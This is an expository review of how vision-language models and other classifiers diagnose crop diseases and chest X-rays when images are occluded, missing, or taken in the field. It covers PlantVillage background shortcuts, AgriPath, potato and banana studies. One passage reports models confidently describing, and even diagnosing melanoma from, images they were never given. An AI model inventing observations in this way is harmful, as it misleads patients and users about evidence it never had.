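Lan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, tested seven open VLMs on three sets of everyday questions, with half or three quarters of each image blacked out or the image removed altogether. POPE's questions are about whether a certain object is present, A-OKVQA's draw on general knowledge, and MME's cover a broader range of skills. The ranges below run from the worst model to the best.

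| Image | POPE accuracy (%) | A-OKVQA accuracy (%) | MME accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 94–98 | 77–90 | 79–92 |
| Half black | 85–89 | 69–79 | 71–86 |
| Three quarters black | 76–81 | 64–72 | 66–81 |
| No image | 50–57 | 38–51 | 50–56 |

Lan and colleagues conclude that accuracy changes little even when images lose a lot of visual detail. But the bottom row shows that the models did use the images, because without them accuracy on POPE's yes-or-no questions fell to about chance. For Qwen3-VL-32B, the image added 46 points on POPE, and blacking out three quarters of it removed 15 of those points. The remaining quarter was often enough for a correct answer, perhaps because part of the object was still visible or because the scene suggested it, as a player on a baseball field suggests a baseball glove.

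Lan and colleagues tested whether models still report an object when only that object is hidden. They used images that contained the object, and the models had answered "yes" to 93–99% of the POPE questions asking whether it was there. With the object's pixels blacked out, the models still said "yes" to 67–94%. That mask leaves a silhouette, which may give the object away. When a full rectangle hid the silhouette as well, the figure fell to 44–84%. Finally, an image generator replaced the object with an unrelated one, so the right answer was always "no". The six models in this test still said "yes" in 27–63% of cases.

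Some of these answers clearly came from the scene rather than the object. A diagnostic model would be doing the same if it named early blight only because the photo showed a tomato plant in August.

#### Covering the finding on a chest X-ray

Few studies have directly tested how occlusion affects diagnostic VLMs. In one detailed test, *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) asked yes-or-no questions about 452 chest X-ray cases. The finding was present in every case, and radiologists had already marked the area that shows it. The researchers blacked out that area and, in a separate run, an area of the same size elsewhere, usually its mirror image on the other side of the chest. The table gives the share of originally correct answers that changed.

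| System | Finding covered (%) | Equal area elsewhere covered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 33.5 | 15.3 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 29.8 | 9.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 17.5 | 13.5 |
| RAD-DINO classifier (no text) | 6.3 | 2.8 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0.0 | 0.0 |

For four of the systems, covering the finding changed more answers than covering something else, so they made some use of the marked area. But at least two thirds of the correct answers stayed the same when that area was blacked out. Part of the reason is that 176 cases came from X-rays with two or more marked areas for the same finding, and the mask hid only one. In the 276 cases with a single marked area, the share of correct answers that changed rose to 37.6% for Gemma and fell to 13.3% for Qwen.

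An unchanged answer is sometimes reasonable. MedGemma changed 69.7% of its answers about oedema (fluid in the lungs) but none about atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung). A collapsed lung can pull the windpipe and diaphragm out of place, so signs of the collapse may extend well beyond the marked area. Similarly, a leaf with a hidden lesion may show yellowing around the covered area.

### Why a model answers anyway

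If the image does not help a generative VLM, the text still makes some answers likelier than others. An idealized calculation separates the two influences. For two diseases *A* and *B*, an image *I* and a question *Q*,

$$\frac{P(A \mid I,Q)}{P(B \mid I,Q)} = \frac{P(I \mid A,Q)}{P(I \mid B,Q)} \times \frac{P(A \mid Q)}{P(B \mid Q)}$$

The first fraction on the right is how much better the image fits *A* than *B*. The second is how much more likely *A* was than *B* before anyone looked at the image. When a thumb covers the lesion, the image fits both diseases equally well, so the first fraction is 1 and the answer depends only on the second. If the farmer mentions tomatoes and a wet week, and those words alone make late blight six times as likely as bacterial spot, the answer is late blight regardless of which disease caused the lesion. VLMs do not carry out this calculation explicitly, but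 they learn associations of this kind from text. An agronomist would use them too, but would probably add that the lesion is hidden.

Models are especially prone to answer without evidence when the question names a disease. Alshehhi and colleagues trained their box-drawing model partly on healthy plants, and it correctly drew no box on 94.1% of healthy images. When they asked it to find a disease that was absent from a picture of a plant with some other problem, it drew no box in only 28.6% of cases, so it had learned to recognize damage much better than to check whether the damage matched the name. The true error rate on these mismatched names is somewhat lower than that result suggests, because a plant pathologist who checked 99 of them agreed in only 81.8% of cases that the named disease was not visible.

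The options in a multiple-choice test contain clues to the answer. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) selected 175 questions from a *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) set that clinicians agreed could not be answered without the picture. Many simply asked for the diagnosis. Guessing among five options would be right 20% of the time, but GPT-5 scored 37.7% without the image. When the researchers replaced the four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, its score fell to exactly 20%. The right answers were still on the list, so the score should not have fallen if GPT-5 had simply been relying on memorized answers. It seems instead to have used the relationships between the original options. With the image present, the same replacement raised the score from 66.3% to 90.9%, since irrelevant options are easy to rule out.

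Models may describe images they were never given. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models of 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, 200 questions about images without attaching any. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. When asked 200 times to describe and diagnose a non-existent skin photo, Gemini 3 Pro gave melanoma as one of its most common diagnoses. A patient whose photo failed to upload could therefore receive an alarming result.

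Not every model does this. When Lotfinia and colleagues removed the X-rays, Gemma-4-26B declined to answer every question about whether a finding was present.

### Medical and crop questions without the picture

The most recent of these tests, *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering* (Pokrywka, Grzybowski and colleagues, 2026), includes GPT-5.6 Sol, a model released in 2026. It collected 286 questions with images from Polish specialist exams and sorted them by how much the answer depended on the image. *AgroBench* (Shinoda, Inoue and colleagues, 2025) ran a similar comparison on crops with an older open model, LLaVA-Next-8B.

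| Questions and model | With image (%) | Without image (%) | Guessing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish exams, image decisive (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 73.57 | 54.29 | 20 |
| Polish exams, other questions (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 84.25 | 80.82 | 20 |
| NEJM questions that need the image (GPT-5) | 66.28 | 37.71 | 20 |
| Naming a crop disease (LLaVA-Next-8B) | 45.47 | 26.10 | 21.77 |
| Choosing how to manage a crop disease (LLaVA-Next-8B) | 72.58 | 70.30 | 15.64 |

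On the 140 Polish questions where the image was decisive, GPT-5.6 Sol got more than half right without the image. The table gives its scores with reasoning mode on, in which it works through a problem before answering. With that mode off, it scored 72.14% with the image and 42.86% without. Reasoning added very little when the image was there and 11 points when it was missing, which suggests that it mainly helped the model answer from the text. Memorized answers may also have raised its score. Pokrywka and colleagues found little sign that the questions were in models' training data, but the OpenAI model they checked was the smaller GPT-5.4-nano.

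Both crop results come from the same model. Without a photo, it was barely better than guessing at naming the disease, but it lost only 2 points on management. Sensible advice, such as removing infected leaves, can often be recognized without knowing the disease. If a service reported only its score for advice, readers would learn almost nothing about whether the model can diagnose from a photo.

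Asadi and colleagues tested four leading models on six general and medical benchmarks and found that they kept 70–80% of their accuracy without images. That figure includes lucky guesses. On a yes-or-no test, a model that scores 80% with images and guesses at random without them would still keep 63% (50/80) of its accuracy. Their experiment with a small language model is more persuasive. They trained it on a large set of chest X-ray questions with all the images removed. On held-out questions from the same set, it outscored the leading VLMs, and it beat the radiologists by more than 10% on average.

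One proposed remedy is to delete every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. On MedXpertQA-MM, a set of expert-level medical questions, this left 514 of 2,000 questions, and GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 65.5% to 41.1%. On a set of questions about microscope images, its accuracy fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. The filter probably overcorrects, because it removes questions whose text points to the right answer but keeps those whose text points to a wrong one. The remaining set is therefore harder than an ordinary test of vision.

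Better questions can make it much harder for models to answer correctly without using the image. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), a general benchmark, models answered 40–69% of the basic questions correctly with the image and only 5–9% without it.

A large fall in accuracy when images are removed does not prove good vision either. GPT-4o scored 3.4% on the 175 NEJM questions without images because it usually refused to answer. Refusing is the right response to a missing picture, but an accuracy score counts it as an error. *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?* (2025) replaced the pictures in 60 Italian medical questions with a blank. According to Lotfinia and colleagues, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by more than 25%, and that of three other models by less than 10%. Similar behaviour may explain GPT-4o's larger fall.

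### Telling robustness from disuse

Suppose two models each name 80% of leaf diseases correctly, and 77% when software covers a random third of every photo. Without any photo, model A scores 25% and model B scores 76%, so the visual gain is 55 points for A and 4 for B. The 3-point drop is small compared with A's visual gain, which means A handled the missing third well. B's drop was small because it was answering mostly from the text and had little visual gain to lose.

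That comparison shows whether the photos contributed anything, but not whether A relied on the lesion, the rest of the leaf or the background. Two more tests with the same question can narrow this down. One covers the lesion and, separately, an equal area of healthy leaf. The other swaps the photo for one with the opposite diagnosis.

| Change to the photo | Model that uses the lesion | Model that uses other parts of the photo | Model that ignores the photo |
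|---|---|---|---|
| Cover healthy leaf | Same answer | May change | Same answer |
| Cover the lesion | Answer changes | Same answer | Same answer |
| Swap for the opposite diagnosis | Answer changes | Usually changes | Same answer |

Lotfinia and colleagues made such swaps on a larger set of chest X-ray questions. They replaced each X-ray with one from a patient who differed on the finding in question, and separately with one from a patient who matched on it. LLaVA-Med-7B changed none of its correct answers after either swap, because it answered "yes" to every question. Its perfect stability under the black masks was therefore not a sign of robustness.

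The RAD-DINO classifier was almost as stable when the finding was covered, changing 6.3% of its answers. But it receives no text, and it changed 59.5% of its correct answers when the X-ray was replaced with one from a patient with the opposite label. It was therefore using the image, though not mainly the marked area. The two systems would be hard to tell apart from the masking results alone.

Tests that swap the X-ray need a control, because an erratic model also changes its answers. Qwen3-VL-32B changed 48.4% of its correct answers when the new X-ray had the opposite label and 25.7% when it had the same label and the answer should have stayed the same. The difference of 22.7 points measures how far the model's answers followed the diagnosis. It equals sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 on the replacement X-rays, so a model that always gives the same answer scores zero. For Mistral-Small-4-119B,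 the difference was 1.4 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

The other half of Qwen's answers stayed the same after an opposite swap, but not necessarily because Qwen relied on the text. RAD-DINO, which uses no text, also kept about 40% of its answers, so some of the unchanged answers are due to poor recognition.

The choice of replacement matters too. Qwen answered "yes" to 30.5% of the questions about findings when given no image, but never when given random noise or a photo of a cat instead of the X-ray. *PSF-Med* (2026), by contrast, found that results with white images and noise were within 2% of each other. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) therefore sensibly tests models with the real image, a blank image, one with shuffled pixels, a similar-looking decoy, and no image.

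The mix of questions can also hide a model's failure to use the image. Lotfinia and colleagues gave the questions, without the images, to MedGemma-27B-text, a language model. It scored 55.3% overall, ahead of LLaVA-Med and Mistral. On the 452 questions where every finding was present, it scored 91.8%, 4.5 points above Gemma-4-26B, mainly by answering "yes". Gemma did better on the questions that depended on the X-ray, where its sensitivity and specificity averaged 63.4%, compared with 53.0% for MedGemma.

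This control would be fairly easy to adapt to crops. Researchers could ask a model "Does this tomato leaf have early blight?" with photos of a diseased leaf, a healthy leaf, the diseased leaf with its lesions covered, and the diseased leaf with an equal area of healthy tissue covered. Plant pathologists should also judge the covered photos, as three radiologists did with the altered X-rays. If they can still name the disease, the photo contains enough evidence to justify the model's unchanged answer.

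## Crop models trained in the laboratory and tested in the field

Much of the research on diagnosing crops from photographs developed around PlantVillage, a collection that David Hughes and Marcel Salathé made public in 2015. It holds about 54,300 pictures of single leaves from 14 crops, sorted into 38 classes such as "tomato, early blight" and "tomato, healthy". The photographers picked each leaf, laid it on a grey or black background and photographed it with a single digital camera. Researchers call the pictures laboratory images, even though they were taken outdoors on sunny or cloudy days.

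Mohanty, Hughes and Salathé (2016), in *Using Deep Learning for Image-Based Plant Disease Detection*, trained two CNNs on PlantVillage images. The better one correctly identified the crop and its condition in 99.35% of the test images. PlantVillage often contains several images of the same leaf. The researchers had records of these repeats for 41,112 images, and they kept each leaf's images together in either the training set or the test set. The model still reached 98.21% when trained on only a fifth of the collection.

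Mohanty and colleagues then collected two small sets of pictures from the web, with 121 and 119 images, and accuracy fell to 31.40% and 31.69%. Random guessing among 38 classes would give 2.6%, so some of what the models had learned carried over to the new pictures. With so few images, however, each figure has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way. The two figures also come from different versions of the model, each the best on its own set, so they slightly overstate accuracy. Mohanty and colleagues describe the pictures only as coming from trusted online sources, such as agricultural advisory services, and taken under different conditions from the training images, though later papers often call them field images.

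A farmer usually knows which crop is sick. When the model had to choose only among the conditions of the right crop, its accuracy on the first set rose to 47.8%. The shorter list also raises the expected accuracy of random guessing, to 22.5%. The model's accuracy covered about 30% of the gap between guessing and a perfect score before the change and about 33% after, so knowing the crop helped mostly by removing wrong options.

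Mohanty and colleagues expected a larger and more varied set of images to be enough to close the gap between laboratory and field accuracy. Noyan (2022), in *Uncovering bias in the PlantVillage dataset*, suspected a flaw in the dataset itself, which more images of the same kind would not fix.

### How a model learns the wrong clue

Shortcut learning happens when a model relies on a clue that predicts the label in the training pictures but has nothing to do with the disease. Training rewards correct labels regardless of how the model arrived at them.

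Suppose that most of the diseased leaves in a collection lie on black cloth and most of the healthy ones on grey. A simple model could add up two clues:

$$s = w_L L + w_B B$$

*L* is +1 if the model detects a lesion and −1 if it does not. *B* is +1 for black cloth and −1 for grey. The weights *w<sub>L</sub>* and *w<sub>B</sub>* come from training, and the model outputs "diseased" when the weighted sum *s* is above zero. Lesions vary and can be faint, so suppose that *L* matches the diagnosis in 90% of the pictures and *B* in 98%. Training will then give the cloth more weight. If the weights are 1 for the lesion and 2 for the cloth, the output follows the cloth whenever the two clues disagree.

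On held-out pictures from the same collection, this model scores 98%. On a farm, where dark and pale backgrounds are equally common behind sick and healthy leaves, it scores 50%. A model that used only the lesion would score 90% in both places if it recognized lesions equally well in both, so the usual test on held-out pictures would rank it lower even though it does better on the farm.

### What the background of PlantVillage gives away

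Noyan kept only eight pixels from each PlantVillage picture, four from the corners and four from the middles of the edges. These pixels show the background and contain no sign of disease. A random forest, a simple classifier that combines many decision trees, still identified the crop and condition in 49.0% of the held-out pictures.

Comparing this result with the 2.6% expected from random guessing slightly exaggerates it because the classes differ in size. About 5,500 of the pictures show oranges with citrus greening, so a model that always gave that answer would be right about 10% of the time, which is still far below 49%. As a control, Noyan applied the same procedure to pictures of handwritten digits and got 11.7% accuracy, close to the 10% expected by chance.

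The background was nearly uniform, so the clue most likely came from how people took the pictures. If they photographed one disease per session, each disease would have its own lighting and its own shade of grey. Noyan calls this capture bias, which covers traces of the device, the photographer's habits and the lighting, as distinct from background bias, a natural link between an object and its surroundings, such as fish and water.

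Cutting out the background addresses only one of the two kinds of bias, because the light that falls on the cloth behind a leaf also falls on the leaf. Mohanty and colleagues had already removed the backgrounds and corrected colour casts, which were very strong in parts of the collection. Their best model's F1 score fell only from 99.34 to 99.25, so it did not need the background to do well on PlantVillage. But the leaf pixels could still have contained other traces of the photography session.

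Noyan looked for one such trace by measuring how blurred each picture was and training a classifier on that number alone. It scored 11.7% on whole pictures and 10.0% on just the leaves. Noyan concludes that removing the background leaves the bias in place. That may be right, but these scores are weak evidence for it, because always answering "citrus greening" would score about as well.

The eight-pixel test also shows only that the clue was available. In *Background Bias Assessment and Mitigation in Plant Disease Detection*, Molhi, Gupta and Algumaei (2026) tested whether a trained CNN used it. Across 15 PlantVillage classes, the model's accuracy was 98.97% on the original pictures, 96.62% on leaves alone against black, and 23.58% on backgrounds with the leaf removed.

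Random guessing would give an accuracy of 6.7% here, and always choosing the largest class would give about 16%. Some of the remaining accuracy may come from the leaf, because the software left the leaf's outline visible in the background pictures. More importantly, the researchers had trained this model partly on leaves with blank or random backgrounds so that it would ignore the background. Its low score on the background pictures shows that such training can work on PlantVillage, but not how much an ordinary model depends on the background.

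*TinyCNN* (2026) traces which parts of an image most influence the predictions of a small CNN trained on PlantVillage. When the model was tested on PlantDoc, a collection of photographs taken in natural surroundings, its accuracy fell sharply and the influential regions shifted from the leaf to the background. This is consistent with shortcut learning, though a model that failed to find the leaf for some other reason might show the same shift.

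### Traces that people cannot see

Phones and cameras also leave traces in images that are too faint for people to notice. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) examined 47 visual encoders. They processed ordinary pictures in known ways, ran them through each encoder, and trained a simple classifier to identify the processing from the encoder's output vectors. With encoders from contrastive VLMs such as CLIP, the classifier could identify which of six compression levels had been used for more than 80% of images.

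Image encoders also pick up traces of the camera that took a photograph. Researchers masked 95% of each picture to stop a classifier from using its subject, then had the classifier identify the camera's manufacturer from among nine. With every contrastive encoder, it was right more than 20% of the time, and with some more than 30%, compared with 11% by chance.

The type of camera used can affect recognition. Ramos and colleagues photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a modern smartphone and once with an older digital camera, and tested how well image encoders could find the matching picture. An encoder that was nearly perfect at this could fall below 85% when all the wrong candidates came from the same type of camera as the query, because it sometimes rated a different object as more similar when the camera matched.

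In a crop collection, the same effect would help or hurt depending on who took which pictures. If one research station photographed all the blight with a phone and another photographed the healthy plants with a camera, traces of each device in the images would raise the model's score on held-out images. But a farmer who photographed a healthy plant with a phone would be more likely to get a diagnosis of blight.

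Encoders from contrastive VLMs were the most sensitive to these traces, and self-supervised encoders, which learn from pictures without labels or captions, were the least sensitive. The researchers suspect that this is because self-supervised training makes strong random changes to the colour and cropping of its pictures. When they trained a contrastive model with such changes, it stored less information about the processing. The largest direct comparison found that VLMs degraded less than CNNs when moved to the field, although this evidence alone might suggest they would degrade more.

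### The AgriPath experiment

Mooraj and colleagues assembled AgriPath from 12 public collections, with 111,307 images of 16 crops and 41 diseases in 65 crop-disease pairs. For the experiments, they reduced it to 28,482 images to balance the classes and, where possible, the numbers of laboratory and field images in each class. They trained each of seven models once on laboratory images only, once on field images only, and once on both. The table gives macro-F1 scores.

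| Model | Type | Lab test after lab-only training | Field test after lab-only training | Field test after field-only training | Field test after training on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | CNN | 96.7 | 4.3 | 73.2 | 69.9 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | CNN | 97.5 | 6.3 | 78.8 | 74.6 |
| SigLIP | Contrastive VLM | 94.9 | 13.5 | 75.6 | 72.9 |
| CLIP | Contrastive VLM | 95.8 | 11.0 | 77.0 | 74.5 |
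| SmolVLM-500M | Generative VLM | 94.5 | 18.3 | 67.3 | 68.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Generative VLM | 88.8 | 23.8 | 73.7 | 74.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Generative VLM | 94.1 | 24.6 | 73.8 | 78.4 |

After laboratory-only training, ResNet-50 was barely better in the field than random guessing, which scored 1.9 on the combined test. Its field score stayed between 3.5 and 4.8 across nine combinations of training settings, so unlucky settings don't explain the poor result. For ConvNeXt-Tiny the range was 5.5 to 7.6. The generative VLMs scored several times higher, but a model with a macro-F1 of 25 is still of little use to a farmer.

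When the training set included field images, every model scored between about 67 and 79 in the field. The type of model mattered much less than the training images, since adding field images raised each model's score by at least about 50 points, far more than any gap between the models in the table.

These higher field scores should also be read with some caution, because the field photographs for training and testing came from the same collections. The test therefore does not include a new region or a new group of photographers, and a model may also have learned to recognize the collections. Noyan raised this problem about an earlier extension of PlantVillage, in which 18 of 58 classes had only field images and 28 had only laboratory images, so the setting alone rules out many answers. AgriPath has some of the same structure. Olives appear only in its laboratory images, so a model trained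 on both kinds of image can rule them out when it detects soil or sky.

Adding laboratory images to the field images lowered the field scores of the CNNs and contrastive VLMs by 2.5 to 4.2 points but raised those of the generative VLMs, by up to 4.6 points for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Differences of this size may not mean much, because ResNet-50's field score after training on both kinds of image ranged from 63.8 to 70.0 depending on the settings. After field-only training, 8.2% of the larger Qwen model's replies matched no label on the list and counted as errors. Across the experiments, about 40% of such replies were blank, and others named things not on the list, such as "icicle apple".

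Models trained on field images also did poorly on laboratory images, scoring only 10.6 to 20.7, although laboratory images look much simpler. Mooraj and colleagues argue that field training transfers better than laboratory training. Their scores support this for the CNNs and contrastive VLMs, but all three generative VLMs scored lower when trained on field images and tested on laboratory images than the reverse.

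### Diseases with no training images

Models trained only on laboratory photographs perform worse on field photographs, both because the field photographs look different and because some show diseases that were not in the training set. The table does not show how much of the drop is due to each cause.

The laboratory images all come from PlantVillage (38 crop-disease pairs), a rice collection (4) and an olive collection (3). Together these cover at most 45 pairs, so at least 20 of the 65 have no laboratory images. A CNN trained only on laboratory images has no examples of those pairs and will score zero on them, even if it handles soil and shadows well.

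Let *s* be the number of pairs with both laboratory and field images. If a model recognized all of these perfectly and never recognized the other 20, its field macro-F1, averaged over the pairs that have field images, would be

$$100 \times \frac{s}{s+20}$$

Oranges and olives have no field images, which removes 4 of the 45 pairs, so *s* is at most 41. It is at least 21, because *Description-Guided CLIP Adaptation with Local Evidence Calibration for Few-Shot Plant Disease Recognition* (2026) reports 21 classes shared by PlantVillage and PlantDoc, and AgriPath includes both collections. The highest possible field score was therefore between 51 and 67 out of 100.

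Dividing the reported scores by this ceiling gives a rough idea of how the models did on diseases that they had trained on:

| Model | Reported field score after lab-only training | Estimated score on the shared pairs |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 4.3 | 6–8 |
| CLIP | 11.0 | 16–22 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 24.6 | 37–48 |

ResNet-50's performance drops sharply under either interpretation. Qwen's result looks considerably better than it did, though still far below the 78.4 it reached with field images in training. The estimates are probably a little low, because each photograph of an unknown disease also counts as a false positive for a disease the model knows. Qwen's estimate may also be pushed upward, because a generative VLM can name a disease from its original training even if the fine-tuning set lacks it. Some of its points may therefore come from the 20 pairs that a CNN could not have identified.

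The relative drops that Mooraj and colleagues report, about 94.5% for the CNNs and 73.5% for the Qwen models, therefore overstate the effect of the change from laboratory to field alone. A fairer test would use only the shared classes, as *Description-Guided CLIP Adaptation* does with 1,968 PlantDoc photographs of the 21 classes. The photographs were checked to confirm that none duplicates a PlantVillage image.

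AgriPath also includes a partial control for models trained on both kinds of image, for which the researchers chose 20 pairs with at least 11 field photographs in the test set. Twelve had balanced numbers of laboratory and field images, and the other eight had mostly laboratory images.

| Pairs | CNN, field F1 | Contrastive VLM, field F1 | Generative VLM, field F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 with balanced images | 82.0 | 79.2 | 82.4 |
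| 8 with mostly lab images | 72.1 | 72.2 | 76.6 |

On the balanced pairs, the CNN and the generative VLM differed by only 0.4 points, or about one photograph, since no pair had more than 23 field photographs in the test set. On the pairs with few field images, the generative VLM led by 4.4 points, or four to eight photographs. The VLM's advantage thus seems to appear mainly where field images are scarce, but the evidence for this is thin.

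### A test on potatoes alone

In *Rethinking Plant Disease Diagnosis*, Benabbas, Brahimi and colleagues (2025) used the same three labels for training and testing (early blight, late blight and no disease), so the missing-disease problem does not arise. They trained seven models on 2,152 PlantVillage pictures of potato leaves and tested them on 945 other photographs from a diagnosis app, from Peru, from Africa and from the internet. They also tested two versions of CLIP zero-shot, using six written descriptions of each condition, such as a leaf with "target-like spots" for early blight.

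| Model | Type | Size of image model (millions of parameters) | Macro-F1 on the test photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | CNN | 25.5 | 30.2 |
| InceptionV3 | CNN | 23.8 | 32.3 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | CNN | 5.3 | 33.7 |
| Swin-T | Vision Transformer | 28 | 35.2 |
| ViT-B/32 | Vision Transformer | 86 | 47.1 |
| Swin-S | Vision Transformer | 50 | 52.7 |
| CLIP-ViT-B/32 | Contrastive VLM, zero-shot | 86 | 56.6 |
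| ViT-B/16 | Vision Transformer | 86 | 61.4 |
| CLIP-ViT-B/16 | Contrastive VLM, zero-shot | 86 | 66.3 |

With this mix of photographs, picking one of the three labels at random would give a macro-F1 of about 32. The CNNs trained on PlantVillage scored 30 to 34, about the same as random guessing. This agrees closely with AgriPath's results, and here every disease in the test was also in the training set. ResNet-50 and InceptionV3 mistook many cases of late blight for early blight, which growers treat differently. AgriPath's CLIP model also distinguished poorly between the two, giving one potato leaf a 45% chance of late blight and 42% of early blight.

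The studies agree less about CLIP. Zero-shot CLIP came first in the potato study but scored only 14.3 in AgriPath on laboratory and field images combined. Choosing among the potato study's three labels is much easier than choosing among AgriPath's 65, and the potato descriptions spelled out the symptoms, while AgriPath's phrases gave only the crop and disease names.

CLIP's lead on potatoes also depends on the measure. Benabbas and colleagues calculated the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random photograph with a given condition above a random one without it. ViT-B/16 scored 0.87 to 0.89 across its five training runs, and the best CLIP model scored 0.80. ViT-B/16 also led on the Matthews correlation coefficient, which takes every kind of right and wrong answer into account, by 0.589 to 0.491.

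The trained models may have predicted "healthy" too rarely, for a reason unrelated to backgrounds: healthy leaves made up 7% of their training pictures but 28% of the test photographs. CLIP was not trained on those pictures, so it could not have learned this bias from them. Some of its advantage over the trained models may therefore come from the difference in label proportions, not from better recognition of leaves in a field.

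### Why the VLMs lost less

The AgriPath models differ in several ways at once, and each difference could explain the order of their field scores.

Model **size** fits the results only in part. Field scores after laboratory-only training rise almost in order of size, from the CNNs (24 and 28 million parameters) to the contrastive VLMs (203 and 427 million) and the generative VLMs (about 600 million to 8.7 billion). On potatoes, Swin-S also beat the smaller Swin-T, a model of the same design, by 17.5 points. But SigLIP did better than CLIP, which is twice its size, and the larger Qwen model scored only 0.8 points higher than the smaller one.

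Whether a model is a CNN or a transformer may matter less than the size of the patches a transformer uses. Swin-T, a transformer about as large as the CNN ResNet-50, scored only 5 points higher on potatoes. Both models' scores varied by about 10 points between training runs, so the difference could easily be chance. ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32 have the same number of parameters, but ViT-B/16 uses patches a quarter of the area and scored 14 points higher, perhaps because small lesions are easier to lose in large patches.

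The CNNs and VLMs also differ in **pretraining**, the general training a model receives before it is adapted to crops. The CNNs were pretrained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs of everyday objects, and the VLMs on much broader collections of pictures with text. The closest comparison is in the potato study, where the CLIP models scored 5 and 10 points higher than ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32, respectively. Each pair has image encoders of the same design and size, but the ViT models were pretrained on ImageNet. The CLIP models also skipped the training on PlantVillage, so the gap could mean that broad pretraining helped or that laboratory training did harm.

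Differences in how much of each model was trained could produce the same pattern. Mooraj and colleagues retrained 64% of ResNet-50's parameters and 51% of ConvNeXt-Tiny's, but only the last layer of CLIP and the equivalent of about 5% of the larger Qwen model. For the generative VLMs they used low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices added to them. Retraining half of a CNN on images with grey backgrounds may overwrite general features useful in the field. The trained share cannot fully explain the pattern, since the generative VLMs had a larger trained share than CLIP and still did better. A CNN with only its last layer trained would have been a useful control.

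Qwen, the larger model, scored 89.9 on laboratory and field images together when the researchers froze its visual encoder and trained only the language part, compared with 90.5 when they trained both. Its encoder evidently already captured most of the information needed to tell these diseases apart. This does not hold for every VLM, since SmolVLM fell from 87.9 to 75.3 when its encoder was frozen.

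Models with broad pretraining can still perform poorly on images from a new collection. *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Bangladeshi Rice Leaf Disease Classifiers* (2026) compared CNNs with DINOv2, a self-supervised Vision Transformer, and trained only a final layer on top of DINOv2. Both types reached a macro-F1 of about 72 when tested on rice leaf images from the same collection they were trained on. On images from a different collection, the CNNs fell to 43.6 and DINOv2 to 45.1. The study attributes the drop to differences in how people took the pictures and in how common each disease was, not to the design of the CNNs.

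DINOv2 had a transformer design and a frozen encoder, but neither gave it a clear advantage on rice. It also belongs to the group of encoders in which Ramos and colleagues found the fewest traces of cameras and processing, so low sensitivity to such traces was not enough either. DINOv2 learned without text, so captions may still help VLMs in the field. Testing this would require two encoders of the same size, trained on the same pictures, one with captions and one without, and adapted to the same laboratory images in the same way.

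## Crops, places and diseases the model was not prepared for

The AgriPath models were tested on field photographs from the same collections as their training images. A farmer elsewhere may grow a different variety, photograph it at a different growth stage, or face a disease missing from those collections.

### What changes from one field to the next

The same infection can look different on two varieties of a crop. A resistant plant may confine a fungus to tiny dead flecks, while a susceptible one develops wide brown lesions. A model trained on the lesions could easily mistake the flecks for insect damage. Symptoms also vary with the strain of the pathogen. A mild strain of a virus may cause only faint mottling, while a severe one kills tissue.

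Symptoms also change as a disease develops. Brown spot and blast on rice, for example, are hard to tell apart early on because both produce brown-black dead patches (Nguyen Quoc, Dao and Quach, 2026, *LeafNet*). The right treatment can also depend on the stage. The AgroBench test includes two photographs of bacterial leaf spot on alfalfa, one early and one severe, and the correct advice is different for each. A plant's age can also affect its appearance, since the lowest leaves of a healthy tomato plant turn yellow as they get old.

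Some of the conditions that look most like plant diseases have other causes. Magnesium deficiency, for example, turns tomato leaves yellow between the veins, as does tomato chlorosis virus. A farmer given the wrong diagnosis might pull up plants that only needed fertilizer. A photograph may not show the difference, in which case only a laboratory test can identify the cause.

Regions also differ in which diseases are common. Suppose disease A was five times as common as disease B where the training photographs were taken, and a new photograph fits B twice as well as A. A model that has learned those frequencies will favour A by 5 to 2. In a region where the two diseases are equally common, the correct odds are 2 to 1 for B.

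A large collection can still leave out most of this variation. LeafNet contains 186,000 leaf photographs, but they come from seven countries, and more than a quarter show coffee.

### A banana model in new regions

*BananaVLM* (Jena and Arjunan, 2026) fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open generative VLM, on 9,018 banana photographs covering healthy plants and eight kinds of disease or damage. The model scored 92.21% on held-out photographs from the same source and 83.28% on a separate collection taken with other cameras in other growing regions.

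The nine-point loss is small compared with the far larger losses of models trained only on laboratory images. Even this probably overstates the effect of the move, because the second collection also contains a different mix of diseases.

| Disease or damage | Recognized, same source (%) | Recognized, new regions (%) | Images from new regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow and black Sigatoka | 99 | 100 | 90 |
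| Moko | 96 | 100 | 55 |
| Bract mosaic virus | 95 | 98 | 50 |
| Cordana | 93 | 92 | 162 |
| Panama wilt | 91 | 90 | 41 |
| Pestalotiopsis | 88 | 77 | 173 |
| Insect damage | 44 | 25 | 86 |

If the model had recognized each disease as often as before, the new mix of diseases alone would have lowered its accuracy to about 86%. That accounts for roughly two thirds of the drop. The rest comes mostly from Pestalotiopsis (a fungal leaf disease) and insect damage, while the other five rows barely change.

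The table does not show how often the model's "yellow and black Sigatoka" labels were wrong. Only 57% of them were correct on the new photographs, compared with 95% at the original source. That class was the largest in the training set, with 2,791 images, and Jena and Arjunan suspect that the model had learned to favour it.

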